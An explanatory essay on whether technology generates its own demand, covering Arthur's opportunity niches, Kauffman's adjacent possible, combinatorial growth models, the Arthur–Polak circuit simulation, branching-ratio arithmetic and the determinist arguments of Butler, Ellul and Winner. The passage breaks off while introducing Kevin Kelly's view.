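# Opportunity niches and the claim that technology generates its own demand for technology

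## What it means to say that technology creates the demand for technology

The claim that technology creates the demand for technology belongs to the economics and history of invention. Its best-known recent version is in *Complexity economics* (2014), by the economist W. Brian Arthur. Arthur argues that most demand for new technology comes from the needs of earlier technology. A new technology needs things such as fuel, parts, repair and control, and inventors meet those needs with further technology, which has needs of its own. The competing, more familiar account is that inventions answer people's wants, so the history of technology is fundamentally a history of what people wanted.

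### The proverb and its reversal

The familiar account has a proverb: necessity is the mother of invention. William Horman, headmaster of Winchester and Eton, put a Latin form of it into a book of sayings for schoolboys in 1519. The earliest exact English wording in *Necessity is the mother of invention*, an entry on the Phrase Finder website, is Richard Franck's, from 1658. (Plato often gets the credit, but the phrase probably owes more to Plato's translators.)

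The reversed proverb, that invention is the mother of necessity, appears in Thorstein Veblen's *The Instinct of Workmanship* (1914). Veblen, an American economist critical of business, was writing about rivalry. A firm that buys typewriters can send more letters, and its competitors must then buy typewriters too or lose the confidence of the people they write to. Veblen thought it beyond reasonable doubt that the typewriter had more than doubled the correspondence needed to do the same amount of business, though he gives no count at that point. Arms races were the clearest case, because a gun becomes outdated when a rival has a better one, long before it wears out. Veblen did not deny that telephones and cars were useful, but he objected that one competitor's advantage becomes everyone else's obligation, whether or not anybody ends up better off.

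Some seventy years later the historian Melvin Kranzberg (1986), in *Technology and History*, made the same six words the second of "Kranzberg's Laws" but meant something different by them. When one part of a system gets ahead of the others, which Kranzberg calls a technological imbalance, the others have to catch up, so the pressure need not come from a rival. A lathe that cuts metal faster needs better lubrication, tougher grinding materials and a quicker way of clearing the waste. Kay's flying shuttle, an eighteenth-century device that sped up weaving, upset the usual ratio of four spinners to one weaver, and Hargreaves, Crompton and others then improved the spinning machinery.

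Another version of the claim, in Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, is that inventions often come before the need for them. *Invention is the Mother of Necessity* (2016), a short summary of Diamond's argument, gives the example of Nikolaus Otto, who built a gas engine in 1866. Horses had by then been carrying people for nearly 6,000 years and were not in short supply, and people were not dissatisfied with the railways. Diamond suggests that many or most inventors were curious tinkerers who had no demand for their product in mind. The design writer Don Norman opens *Technology First, Needs Last* with a quotation that makes a similar point, that people who already have a tool are very good at finding new uses for it.

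These mechanisms have little in common beyond the slogan. Veblen's typewriter creates demand mainly for more typewriters, while Kranzberg's lathe creates demand for different technologies, which is what Arthur means. Otto's engine fits neither Arthur's claim nor the proverb that necessity is the mother of invention very well, because, according to Diamond, neither people nor existing machines needed it.

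### Complements, derived demand and niches

Arthur defines a technology as a means to a human purpose. This includes devices, methods and processes, so a surgical procedure and an algorithm are both technologies. Arthur also includes organizations, laws and institutions, which is broader than ordinary usage and causes problems later, when technologies have to be counted. In the collective sense, "technology" is the whole stock of such means. *Combination* means making a new technology out of existing ones. The laser printer, for instance, combines a laser, a digital processor and xerography. The processor directs the laser to draw an image on a copier's drum.

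A *complement* is a good that makes another good useful, or more useful, as a screwdriver does a screw. The example comes from *Innovation and The Evolution of the Economic Web*, by the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman (2019), which treats the whole economy as a web of complements and substitutes (a nail is a substitute for a screw). Some complements are also *supporting technologies*, meaning that somebody needs them to make, run, supply, repair or manage the other good. Oil refining is a supporting technology for the car. Kauffman lists the motel among the car's complements because motels make a car more valuable to its owner, but the motel is not a supporting technology, since cars can run without it.

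Economists call demand of this kind *derived demand*, meaning demand that exists only because people want something else. Alfred Marshall explained in *Principles of Economics* (1890) that people want bread directly, but want a flour mill or an oven only because these help to make bread.

Arthur uses the term *opportunity niche* for an unmet need that a new technology could fill. The need may come from people (a disease with no treatment) or from other technologies (an engine with no suitable fuel). Covering both with one term is convenient for describing how an economy grows, but it makes it harder to tell what share of needs comes from each source.

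Kauffman distinguishes two senses of the word "need". A screw needs a screwdriver in the sense that it is useless without one, whereas a person who needs two boards joined wants something. Kauffman thinks that economists attend mostly to the human sense, and that the other kind of need drives much of the growth of the economy. This is consistent with Kauffman's view that demand ultimately depends on human purposes. If people stopped joining boards, a screw would still be useless without a screwdriver, but nobody would pay for either. The screw's kind of need turns into demand only through a buyer with the human kind, who may be many steps away. Much of the argument about Arthur's thesis is about how much that distant buyer matters.

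### Where the parts come from and where the need comes from

Old technologies supply the parts for new ones and also create demand for them. In Arthur's example, the vacuum tube made possible radio transmission, relay circuits, early computers and radar. The computer created a need for data storage, programming languages and solid-state switches.

Existing technology can supply the parts for a new technology without creating the need for it. Arthur discusses penicillin in *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?*, an excerpt from his 2009 book *The Nature of Technology*. Fleming's discovery became a treatment only because biochemical methods already existed to isolate the active substance in the mould, purify it and produce it, but the need for a treatment came from illness. Earlier technology supplied both the parts and the need for the triode, a vacuum tube with three electrodes. Lee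 de Forest added the third electrode to an existing tube in the hope of amplifying the feeble radio signals of the day.

Much of what Arthur has published is about the supply of technology rather than the demand for it. His statement that technology "creates itself out of itself", for example, means that people always build new technologies from existing ones. Arthur therefore calls the stock of technology *self-producing*, or autopoietic, and compares it to a coral reef, which builds itself through the activity of small organisms. The comparison takes human activity as given, so it doesn't explain why people build new technologies.

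The same goes for a computer experiment that Arthur ran with Wolfgang Polak. Their program combined simple logic circuits at random and built on earlier combinations to produce increasingly complicated circuits. According to an account on the Santa Fe Institute's website, the program worked from a long, fixed list of needs, such as adding 3-bit numbers. The result is good evidence that complicated technologies can arise by combination, but it can't show that new technologies create new needs, because no circuit could add to the list. Arthur's later summaries vary on this point. The slides for *Combinatorial Evolution* (Arthur, 2016) say both that new elements are made from old ones and that they form niches for further elements. The abstract of a chapter with the same title (Arthur, 2025) describes only the making of new elements from old ones. That part is hard to dispute, and the controversy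 is about whether technologies also create demand for new ones.

Even on the demand side, a need does not produce the technology that would meet it. Kauffman says the mainframe computer did not cause the personal computer, but created a wide market that the personal computer could enter easily. Kauffman calls this "enabling" and extends the idea to later technologies. The personal computer enabled word processing, the resulting files created an opportunity for the modem, and file sharing created one for the World Wide Web. But the modem came earlier than this sequence suggests. Engineers were using modems to send data over telephone lines in the 1950s, before anyone had a personal computer. A modem complements a computer full of files, but that does not show that the files led to the modem.

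### A weak, a middle and a strong claim

Writers on the subject often run together three claims that need very different evidence.

The weak claim is that new technologies have complements. For example, Edison's carbon microphone and the central switchboard followed Bell's telephone. A series of important technologies that worked fully with what already existed would be evidence against the claim. Some inventions surely do, such as a nail made of better steel, which works with an old hammer. New technologies also remove needs. Kauffman points out that when the car replaced the horse, the smithy and the buggy whip disappeared too, so a fair test would subtract the needs that vanish from those that appear. The weak claim is safe as a rough generalization, but it settles very little.

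The middle claim is Arthur's, that most of the demand for technology comes from "the needs of technologies themselves". *Complexity economics* supports it with the example of the car, which needs oil exploration, drilling, refining, mass manufacture, petrol distribution and maintenance. This favorable example shows that one technology can have many supporting technologies, but not that most inventions are of that kind. Testing the claim would require sampling inventions without regard to how well they illustrate it, then establishing what problem each inventor was working on. The results would support the claim if a large majority of the inventors set out to make, run, supply or repair earlier technology, and weaken it if most were seeking food, health, comfort or amusement, or were tinkering in Diamond's sense.

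Two decisions could change the result of such a count. The first is where to stop tracing what a technology serves. A refinery serves cars, and a car serves somebody who wants to get to work. Following every chain to its end, as Marshall's definition suggests, always leads to a person, so the middle claim fails before any counting. The claim is worth testing only if the tracing stops at the first link. The second decision is how broadly to define technology. Arthur lists child-safety laws among the arrangements made in response to the excesses of the Victorian mills. Counting laws as technologies raises the share of technology that responds to technology, although in that case the need was the children's.

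The strong claim is that the process would continue whatever people wanted. Kranzberg attributes something close to it to Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner, and contrasts it with the historian Lynn White Jr.'s view that a device "merely opens a door". Kranzberg doesn't fully accept White's view either, because an open door invites people through and they may not be able to turn back. Evidence for the strong claim would be cases in which people wanted to stop a technology and had the means to, but got it anyway. Lasting refusals would count against it, as would technologies that changed course when tastes or laws did. Alan Dix's *books*, a review of Arthur and the historian George Basalla, suggests two places to look for such evidence, since people affect technology when they come up with something new and again when they select among the results, as buyers or through rules such as emissions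 limits for cars.

"Whatever people wanted" is also ambiguous. The strong claim could mean that human wants play no part, which is almost certainly false and fits poorly with a definition of technology as a means to human purposes. It could also mean that people's wants, taken together, do not steer the outcome. Veblen's arms race shows how this could be true, since the parties compete because none of them wants to be beaten, and they can still end up somewhere none of them would have chosen. Only evidence can decide how often this happens.

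A simple calculation shows how the claims differ. Suppose inventors make 100 technologies to meet human wants, and each new technology leads, on average, to a third of another one (this average is the *branching ratio*). The 100 lead to about 33 more, those to about 11, and so on, for a total of 150. Fifty of the 150, or one third, meet needs that technology created, so the weak claim holds but the middle claim doesn't. More generally, for any branching ratio *r* below one, the total is 100/(1 − *r*) and the share that meets needs created by technology is *r*, so the middle claim requires a ratio above one half. At a ratio of one or more, the chain need never die out, and invention could continue without any new human want. Arthur describes a similar threshold for networks in general, where consequences stop dying out once the chance that one event causes another is high enough. The calculation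 is crude because it gives every invention a single origin. Even a ratio above one wouldn't make the strong claim true, because people would still have to keep wanting the cars for which the refineries exist.

Arthur defends the middle claim. Ellul and Winner, at least as Kranzberg reads them, defend the strong claim that technology grows by its own logic and people serve it. Others reject both claims and hold that human wants and choices decide what gets invented. The three sides disagree about how much invention answers needs that earlier technology created, and about whether complementary inventions arrive without help. They also disagree about whether problems caused by technology must have technical solutions, whether a society can give up a technology it has come to depend on, and whether people direct the combining of technologies or only carry it out.

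## The case that most demand for technology comes from technology

Arthur's case starts from the claim, in *The Nature of Technology* (2009), that nothing new would appear in technology without unmet needs. Otto's gas engine is a problem for this claim, unless a need can exist before anybody notices it. The source of these needs is contested. Arthur and Polak (2004), in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, mention both human needs and the needs of technologies, without saying which are more important. In the later essay on complexity economics, Arthur attributes the larger share to technologies.

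The best argument for that ranking is probably numerical, although Arthur doesn't put it quite this way. Arthur and Polak's examples of human needs are food, transport, cures for diseases, communication, and the drainage of fields and mines. The list is short, and most of it would have been familiar to the Romans. The number of technologies has grown enormously since Roman times, and people have to make, power, supply and repair every one of them. If each technology brings even a few needs of its own, technical needs should eventually outnumber human ones.

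The need to keep mines dry, one item on the list, arguably belongs with the needs that come from technology. A mine is a means of getting coal or tin, so it counts as a technology under Arthur's definition, and the pump that keeps it dry is a supporting technology. Thomas Newcomen built his steam engine to drive such pumps, so the steam engine, which was later used in locomotives, began as an answer to a technical need.

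The argument compares broad headings with particular items, which weakens it. "Food" is one heading, but it covers thousands of separate wants, and technical needs would also look few if grouped under headings like "power" and "repair". To strengthen the argument, Arthur has to show how one technology leads to the next.

### Six steps, with the locomotive as the example

Arthur describes the growth of the economy as an algorithm, meaning a set of steps that trigger one another, and illustrates it with the railway locomotive:

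1. People make a new technology out of existing ones, and it joins those in use. The locomotive combined the steam engine, the boiler, cranks and iron wheels. Arthur dates its arrival to around 1829, though Richard Trevithick had run one on rails in 1804.
2. The new technology becomes available to replace older technologies, or components inside them. Locomotives replaced the horses that pulled trains of wagons.
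3. It opens niches for supporting technologies and for new ways of organizing work. Locomotives needed iron rails, and somebody had to organize the railways.
4. If older technologies fall out of use, their needs disappear too, and the things that met those needs may fall idle. Canals and horse haulage declined.
5. The new technology becomes available as a component of further technologies. The locomotive became a key component in the transport of goods.
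6. Costs and prices across the economy adjust, which changes the incentives for the next round of invention.

Several steps can happen at once, and any of them can set off others. Arthur concludes that the sequence may never end.

That conclusion supports the claim about demand less than it appears to. Only steps 3 and 4 deal directly with how needs open and close. Step 5 concerns the supply of parts, and so does most of Arthur's 2025 chapter on combinatorial evolution, in which he finds that new elements are also built from old ones in chemistry, mathematics and language. An economy could keep inventing indefinitely because new parts kept making human wants easier to satisfy. All six steps would still operate, but technology would account for only a small part of the demand.

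Arthur's claim depends on step 3, and the locomotive is a slightly awkward example of that step. Horses were already pulling wagons along iron rails in the eighteenth century, so the locomotive created a need only for stronger ones. Trevithick's engine was heavy enough to break the cast-iron rails under it, and ironmasters later rolled tougher rails from wrought iron.

The car and the oil refinery have a similar history. Refiners had been making lamp oil for decades before cars were common, and petrol was a by-product with few uses. The car created a need for more petrol from each barrel of crude, which refiners met in the 1910s by "cracking" heavy oil into lighter molecules. In both cases the new technology led to further invention, as Arthur says, but the result was a better version of something that already existed. So not everything a car depends on was invented because of the car.

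Step 4 works against the claim, and Arthur deserves credit for including it in the algorithm. When a canal closes, it no longer needs lock gates or barges, and anyone working on a better lock gate loses their market. But it is hard to work out how much demand to subtract. Railways replaced horses on long journeys, yet the number of working horses in Britain kept rising through the railway age because many more short trips were needed to carry goods to and from the stations. Arthur does not estimate how many needs appear at step 3 for each one that vanishes at step 4.

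### Chains of needs in the factory, the car and the printer

Arthur's car example covers only the car's immediate needs for fuel, manufacture and maintenance. The factory system is a better example because it shows a longer chain of needs. In Arthur's account, textile machinery first replaced hand manufacture in cottages. It also made possible the factory, a larger arrangement in which the machines were only one component. Factories needed workers, who needed housing nearby. Meeting those needs created others, and after a hundred years or more the result was the Victorian industrial system.

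Arthur argues that the chain of technologies and needs branches at every point. He anticipates the complaint that a simple sequence, in which technology A creates need B and technology C meets it, is too neat. A factory also needed a source of power, ropes and pulleys to carry that power to the machines, a way of keeping track of materials, bookkeeping, management, and delivery of the finished goods. Each of these had components and needs of its own. Arthur compares the pattern to an embryo's arteries dividing into smaller and smaller vessels.

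Arthur's chain is persuasive as history, but its housing link shows how hard it would be to measure the share of demand that comes from technology. People needed somewhere to live before there were factories, and factories changed where they needed it and how many needed it at once. The housing can be accurately described as a response to the factory system, as Arthur does, or as a response to the wish for shelter, as someone who thinks human wants drive invention would.

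Technical needs also arise while an invention is still being developed. Arthur's lecture slides *Technology and Combinatorial Evolution* (2016) give the example of Gary Starkweather, who was working on the laser printer in 1972. The design required ways to modulate the laser and to move the beam quickly. A mirror could move the beam, but the mirror's facets had to line up, and Starkweather solved that problem optically. The need for aligned facets came from the design, and presumably not from office workers, who wanted printed pages.

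If every subproblem of this kind counts as a need, Arthur's claim is almost impossible to refute. Any complicated invention has dozens of subproblems and perhaps one final purpose, so technical needs would outnumber other needs even if every finished product went straight to a consumer. The claim is more informative, but less certain to be true, if it concerns finished technologies that people develop and sell separately, such as the refinery or the railway signal.

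### The economic web and the theory of niches

Kauffman reaches a similar picture by imagining the economy as a diagram, with a dot for every good and service and lines connecting each one to its complements and substitutes. Fifty thousand years ago there might have been a few thousand dots. He puts the number in New York alone today at over a billion, which is clearly a guess, but the growth is not in doubt. Each new good or service creates room for complements and substitutes that don't exist yet. Kauffman calls what could come next the "adjacent possible", and argues that it grows with the number of goods and services, just as a handyman has more options in a garage full of junk than in an empty one.

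The red lines matter for Arthur's claim because a substitute serves the same purpose as the good it competes with. Someone who invents an alternative to the screw is still responding to people who want to join boards. The web can therefore grow quickly, with each good leading to the next, while much of the demand still comes from human needs. Kauffman also describes a man in Tokyo whose small apartment was full of books. He copied the books with his iPhone, sold them to free up space, and built a business doing the same for other families. The phone made the business possible, but the families paid for the service because they needed space.

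Kauffman and several co-authors have turned these ideas into a theory of economic niches. *On the emergence of ecological and economic niches* (Cazzolla Gatti, Koppl and colleagues, 2020) defines a niche as a potential market and argues that new goods create niches for other goods, much as new species create niches for other species. It calls this process autocatalytic, a term from chemistry for a reaction whose products speed it up. *A new niche emergence theory for economics* (2020), a summary from the Konrad Lorenz Institute, gives the example of the personal computer, which opened markets for the mouse, the CD, the joystick and online shopping.

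These niches differ somewhat from Arthur's. A personal computer runs well without a joystick, and joysticks sold because people wanted to play games. The joystick is a complement of the computer but not a supporting technology, so the theory counts some niches that are weak evidence for the claim that demand comes from the needs of technologies themselves. The theory also gives people a role, and *The Nature of Economic Emergence* (Fath, Koppl and Cazzolla Gatti, 2021) describes entrepreneurs as using experience and intelligent search to find and fill niches that are already open.

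Some of the same researchers have a mathematical model of how the variety of goods grows. In *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (2018), by Koppl, Kauffman and colleagues, tinkerers modify an existing good or put several together, and each attempt has a small, fixed chance of producing something worth having. In its simplest form, the expected number of new goods in a period is

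α₁ × (number of single goods) + α₂ × (number of pairs) + α₃ × (number of triples) + …

where each α is the chance that a combination of that size succeeds. Ten goods make 45 pairs and 120 triples, and twenty goods make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Doubling the number of goods thus multiplies the pairs by about four and the triples by more than nine. Variety increases very slowly for a long time and then explodes, with no change in the underlying process. Koppl, Cazzolla Gatti and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Technology*, tested a later model of this type on 2,000 years of world GDP and on US patents filed between 1835 and 2010. They conclude that the Industrial Revolution was a combinatorial explosion of this sort, long in coming but inevitable.

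Even if they are right, we can learn very little about demand from the model. A new good succeeds if it is worth more than the goods it displaces, and the formula doesn't distinguish between goods that are valuable to consumers and those that are valuable because a machine needs them. The fit to GDP doesn't help us tell them apart either, because many processes in which growth depends on what already exists will produce a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise.

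(There is also some tension with Kauffman's own position. Kauffman argues that nobody can list what the adjacent possible contains, so nobody can assign probabilities to it, yet the model runs on fixed probabilities. It may escape the problem because it predicts how many goods will appear and not which ones.)

*Emergence of Autocatalytic Sets in a Simple Model of Technological Evolution* (2022) models something closer to Arthur's supporting technologies by adding "catalysts" to the combinatorial model. These are goods that help make other goods without being used up, such as a lathe used to make table legs. In this model, groups of goods that help produce one another are very likely to form. This is a good reason to expect technologies to depend on each other, but Arthur's claim also requires that the lack of a lathe leads people to invent one.

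### A simulation with a fixed list of needs

Arthur and Polak's computer experiment comes closest to a controlled test of any part of the argument. Its technologies are logic circuits, which turn inputs of 0s and 1s into outputs of 0s and 1s. In most runs the program started with a single component, the NAND gate, which outputs 0 if both inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. Arthur and Polak also gave it a list of needs, which were useful functions ranging from negation to adding two 8-bit numbers.

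At each step the program picked up to twelve existing components, wired them together at random and compared the result with the list of needs. It kept any circuit that came closer to meeting a need than all earlier circuits, or that did the same job as an existing circuit with fewer parts. Each circuit it kept became a component for later steps. A standard run lasted 250,000 steps, which took about 20 hours according to *An Experiment in Evolution*, an excerpt from Arthur's 2009 book.

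The program produced some surprisingly complicated circuits, including, in several runs, one that correctly adds two 8-bit numbers. Blind luck can't explain this, because the number of possible functions with an 8-bit adder's sixteen inputs and nine outputs has more than 177,000 digits, and only one of those functions is correct addition. The program built its complicated circuits by first finding simpler ones that met simpler needs, then using those as parts.

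Arthur and Polak then changed the list of needs to see what difference it made:

| Needs on the list | Result |
|---|---|
| The full, varied list | Some runs took more than 675,000 steps to produce even a 4-bit adder |
| A short list chosen to lead towards adders | An 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps |
| The same short list without the "full adder" | No 2-bit adder in a million steps |

A full adder, the usual building block for larger adders, adds two bits and a carried bit. Without it, the short list of needs still included negation, some other basic functions and adders of every size from one bit to eight. Removing that one intermediate need stopped the program from reaching the next stage.

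When the full adder was on the list, the program sometimes found the 2-bit adder first, because it had kept circuits that came close to being full adders and these were also useful for the 2-bit adder. So the need for a full adder had an effect even before any circuit met it. The intermediate needs also had to be relevant. When Arthur and Polak replaced them with random functions of the same size, the program did worse.

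This is strong evidence that complicated technologies depend on intermediate needs, at least when the search is random. (Human engineers can plan ahead, and could build a full adder as a step toward a larger one.) But the fixed list doesn't explain where intermediate needs come from. Arthur and Polak say they would have preferred needs to arise from agents living in the artificial world, but left this out for simplicity.

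The program would have behaved the same way if every need on the list had stood for a human want. As a real-world parallel, Arthur suggests that radar might not have developed without radio and the need for radio communication. Radio was the intermediate technology, but it met people's need to talk to each other over long distances.

The simulation has a counterpart to step 4. A circuit that met no need on the list could survive as long as another circuit used it as a part. When a better design replaced that other circuit, the part could become useless, and so could the parts inside it. Arthur and Polak measured these collapses over twenty runs and found many small ones and a few large ones, roughly following a power law. The simulation has no counterpart to step 3, on which Arthur's claim about demand depends. A program could test that step by letting each successful circuit add new needs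 to the list, such as a need to check that circuit's output for errors.

### "Most demand" and "self-driving" are different claims

Suppose that Arthur is right and most inventions do answer the needs of technology. It is tempting to conclude that technology would then keep growing by itself. Extending the earlier calculation with 100 inventions shows why this doesn't follow. (The model is only an illustration, and none of the writers above uses it.)

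Let human wants start *u* inventions a year, instead of a single batch of 100, and let *m* be the branching ratio (*r* in the earlier calculation). If *R* is the total number of inventions a year and the process has settled down to a steady rate, then *mR* of them answer technological needs and the other *u* answer human wants:

*R* = *u* + *mR*

So *R* = *u*/(1 − *m*) when *m* is below 1, and the share of inventions that answer technological needs is again just *m*.

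The table below assumes ten inventions a year from human wants. The last column assumes that these inventions stop, that the follow-up to each invention takes one year, and that *m* stays the same.

| *m* | Inventions a year | Share answering technological needs | Further inventions after the human-started ones stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 50% | 20 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 80% | 200 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 90% | 900 |
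| 0.95 | 200 | 95% | 3,800 |

At *m* = 0.8, four in five inventions meet the needs of technology, so technology is the source of most demand. But if human wants stop prompting new inventions, the yearly total falls from 50 to 40, then to 32, and drops below one in the eighteenth year. The process dies out slowly enough that someone watching the first few years might think it could sustain itself.

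Human wants also matter more in this model than their share suggests. At *m* = 0.95 they directly account for only one invention in twenty, but *R* is proportional to *u*, so if human wants started twice as many inventions, the total would double, including inventions that serve other technologies, such as refineries and railway signals. A survey that found 95% of inventors working on technical problems would support Arthur's claim, but it would also be consistent with human wants controlling the overall pace of invention.

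The threshold for a self-sustaining process is still *m* = 1, where the formula for *R* stops applying because there is no steady rate. At exactly 1, without new human wants, the average stays level, but random variation will eventually end the chain.

The value *m* is an average over all inventions, including the many that lead to nothing, and it counts only new inventions, so it can be lower than Arthur's examples suggest. Arthur lists six supporting technologies for the car alone. Suppose a typical invention opens three niches. If existing technologies can fill half of them, and another 0.7 close because something displaces the invention before they are filled, *m* is 0.8. Arthur's step 4 and the history of the refinery are both reasons to think such adjustments are large.

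The long rise in the number of inventions doesn't show whether *m* is above 1 either. It could also happen with *m* well below 1 if *u* has been growing because there are more people with more money to spend on what they want. Arthur's statement that the sequence of inventions may never end is compatible with both possibilities, because even at *m* = 0.8 the sequence continues as long as people keep wanting new things.

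## The case that technology grows by its own logic and people serve it

The claim that technology grows by its own logic and people serve it is stronger than Arthur's claim about where the demand for technology comes from. It is usually called technological determinism, a term used mostly by critics. The writers who come closest to holding it disagree about much, including whether to be alarmed, and they allow more room for human choice than their critics tend to notice.

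### Butler's machines and the people who tend them

Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863) is an early, partly joking version of this argument. Butler, later known as a novelist, was farming sheep in New Zealand when he wrote it as a letter to a Christchurch newspaper, four years after Darwin's *Origin of Species* was published. The letter treats machines as a new kingdom of life that descends from the lever and develops much faster than animals or plants.

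Butler anticipates the objection that machines cannot reproduce. They depend on people to build, fuel and repair them, and would fare badly if mankind died out. But people depend on machines too, and Butler thinks the balance is shifting, because more people every day spend their working lives tending machines. He predicts that people will eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, well looked after but not in control. He recommends destroying every machine immediately, and argues that if readers reply that this is impossible, their reply shows that people's servitude has already begun.

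Being unable to do without machines doesn't show that people serve them, since people can't do without drinking water either and don't serve it. The letter also says that usefulness to people works on machines as natural selection works on living things, which seems to mean that people decide which machines survive.

Butler returned to the subject in *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a country that has destroyed most of its machinery. Three chapters reproduce "The Book of the Machines", the treatise that persuaded the inhabitants to do so. Its fictional author argues that machines can have a reproductive system even though they need people to reproduce, just as red clover has one but needs the bumblebee. The treatise also argues that people carry on the struggle for existence on behalf of machines, which cannot do it themselves. People still choose which machines to use, but anyone who fails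 to adopt the better machine and scrap the worse one falls behind competitors. This second argument does not depend on machines being alive, and it has held up much better than the comparison with clover.

Butler was not a simple believer. A second Erewhonian writer replies that machines are extra limbs, which would make them part of the people who use them. In his preface, Butler traces a few pages of the novel to a second newspaper article, which took a different view of machines, and says this view eventually led to the theory of evolution in *Life and Habit* (1877).

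### Ellul's self-augmentation

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued this case seriously in *The Technological Society*, which first appeared in French in 1954. The book is about what he calls technique, meaning every method, in any field, that people have reasoned out for the sake of efficiency. Administration, advertising and athletic training count, along with machinery. This definition is about as broad as Arthur's definition of technology, but it adds the aim of efficiency.

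Ellul argues that technique now grows almost without decisive human intervention, and calls this self-augmentation. The argument has several premises, which are easier to judge separately:

1. Technique advances mainly through a mass of small, anonymous improvements, and only rarely through great inventors. Nearly everyone in a modern society is looking for a better way to do their job, so improvements accumulate without anybody planning the total.
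2. Each new technique makes others possible. The internal combustion engine, for example, opened the way to the car and the submarine.
3. Each new technique raises problems that only more technique can treat. Industry crowded people into cities, city life was hard to bear, and an entertainment industry grew up to make it bearable.
4. Within a given civilization, the movement is irreversible.
5. Because techniques combine, they multiply and do not merely add up, so growth is geometric.

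The premises about small improvements, new possibilities and geometric growth could be true even if human wants decided everything. An anonymous mechanic who makes a slightly better valve is probably trying to please a customer. The models of combination by Koppl and colleagues produce explosive growth with no assumptions about who wants the results. Ellul's conclusion therefore depends on the other two premises. If people could treat the problems of technique in some other way, or could go back, technique would grow only as far as they let it.

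Ellul defines technique so broadly that the premise about problems seems better supported than it is. Suppose a city responds to traffic by charging drivers to enter the centre. The charge is a rational method for getting a result, so it counts as technique and fits the premise. Almost any deliberate response would fit too, so the premise can be true in this sense without giving us grounds for expecting more machines.

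Ellul goes further than most in playing down choice. In a passage that Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) quotes at length, Ellul says that a person choosing between techniques is only "a device for recording effects and results obtained by various techniques". In his view, the person picks the more efficient method, and a machine could have made the same selection. But somebody has to decide how to measure efficiency, for example whether a car that uses less fuel is more efficient than one that accelerates faster. Ellul would reply that modern people have stopped discussing ends and apply efficiency by habit, but habits can change.

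Winner, an American political theorist sympathetic to Ellul, corrects a common misunderstanding by pointing out that Ellul accepts that technique can advance only by satisfying social needs, and that people want and decide things at every step. Ellul's sequel to *The Technological Society*, *The Technological System* (1977), has a chapter on "absence of finality", by which he means that technique grows out of what is already possible and not towards a goal.

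### Winner's technological imperative

Winner's own contribution is to explain how people who begin by choosing a technology can end up obliged to serve it. *Autonomous Technology* defines the technological imperative this way: "technologies are structures whose conditions of operation demand the restructuring of their environments". A device works only under certain conditions, and people who want it to work have to supply them. Winner adds that no occult force is involved.

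Some of the conditions are instrumental, meaning the device depends on other devices and organizations. Others are economic, meaning it needs energy, materials, labour or information. Economic requirements can create new scarcities. Winner points out that there was no shortage of hearts until surgeons learned to transplant them.

So far this resembles Arthur's opportunity niches, and Winner also uses the car as an example. But the imperative is broader, because technologies also require many things that are not technology. Transplant surgeons need donors, and factories need workers who arrive on time. Winner quotes the economist W. W. Rostow, who says modernizing societies need to loosen family ties and judge people by how well they perform specialized jobs. Cases like these support the idea that people adjust to technology more than the idea that technology creates demand for more technology.

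In practice, people who want a result and have chosen a means to it must also supply whatever that means requires. Winner gives two reasons why this is harder to escape than it sounds. First, people rarely know all the requirements when they make the original choice, so a society can end up making enormous investments that it never chose and might have tried to avoid. Second, people face moral pressure to meet the requirements. Once a society runs on electricity, building enough power stations looks like good sense, and anyone who objects seems to be against heating and hospitals.

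Yet the imperative applies only to people who still want the result and still want it by that means. Winner admits that the same logic applies to any serious commitment, and compares having a technology to having a child. The comparison is good, but it weakens the case for a logic peculiar to technology. Parents also have obligations they didn't foresee, and we don't usually conclude from this that children have got out of control.

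### Reverse adaptation

A critic can therefore fully accept the imperative and still say that human wants come first. Winner responds to this objection with his second idea, *reverse adaptation*, which is the adjustment of human ends to suit the means available.

A person's goals can shift to fit the available technology. Winner describes how "I want to get around" becomes "I want a car", and the wish to talk to people becomes a need for a national telephone network. Measurement can also change goals. In American schools in the 1970s, what machines could mark began to determine what counted as an education. The schools relied on multiple-choice tests for college entrance because computers could score them. The tests did not measure writing, so teachers had less reason to teach it, and an official of the testing organization passed on teachers' warnings that students would stop learning to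 write.

Winner's more ambitious examples involve large organizations built around a technology. According to *Autonomous Technology*, these organizations can control their markets, capture the agencies that regulate them, look for a new mission when the old one ends, use advertising to create demand for what they supply, and discover a crisis that justifies their expansion. After putting people on the moon, for example, NASA proposed a shuttle, planetary missions and space colonies. Winner thinks the underlying argument was always that the team must not break up.

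These examples matter because Marshall's account of derived demand ends with a person who wants something for its own sake. If the makers of existing technology can shape that want, the chain does not really end there. The earlier model of yearly inventions can show how much difference this would make, although Winner uses no such model. Let independent human wants start *w* inventions a year, let *m* be the branching ratio as before, and let *k* be the average number of inventions a year that answer wants cultivated on behalf of each existing year's invention. Then

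*R* = *w* + *kR* + *mR*, so *R* = *w*/(1 − *m* − *k*)

With *w* at 10 and *m* at 0.8, there are 50 inventions a year if nobody cultivates any wants. If *k* is 0.1, there are 100. At *k* = 0.2 the denominator reaches zero, and the process no longer settles at a level determined by independent wants. A modest amount of reverse adaptation could therefore turn a process that depends on people into one that largely sustains itself. This would be hard to detect, because a survey that stopped at the first link would count every invention made for a cultivated want as a response to human wants.

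Nobody in this tradition has measured how large *k* is. Winner says that cultivated wants are real, and accepts that wants have always depended on what a society has to offer. He claims that deliberate manipulation is now much greater than in the past, though many heavily advertised products fail. He supports the claim mostly with a reading of Ellul and of John Kenneth Galbraith, an economist who argued that big firms plan their markets instead of responding to them.

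The cases of organizations in search of a mission also look less one-sided because the organizations sometimes lost. One of Winner's examples is the American supersonic airliner. Boeing wanted the contract and Seattle wanted the jobs, but Congress stopped the money in 1971. NASA got its shuttle but no colonies. These organizations did argue for their own survival, but their behaviour can be explained by salaries, profits and votes. When Winner writes that a "system" decides to control its own ends, he is describing an aggregate that includes people, many of whom had something to gain.

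### Kelly's friendlier version

Kevin Kelly, who helped to found the magazine *Wired*, makes similar observations but reaches a much more cheerful conclusion. In *What Technology Wants* (2010), he recalls noticing as a teenager that television and cars seemed able to make people serve them and acquire more technology, such as motorways and drive-in cinemas, and he kept his distance. When he later encountered early computer networks, he expected them to be deadening, but found people using them to meet, collaborate and write more than they ever had.

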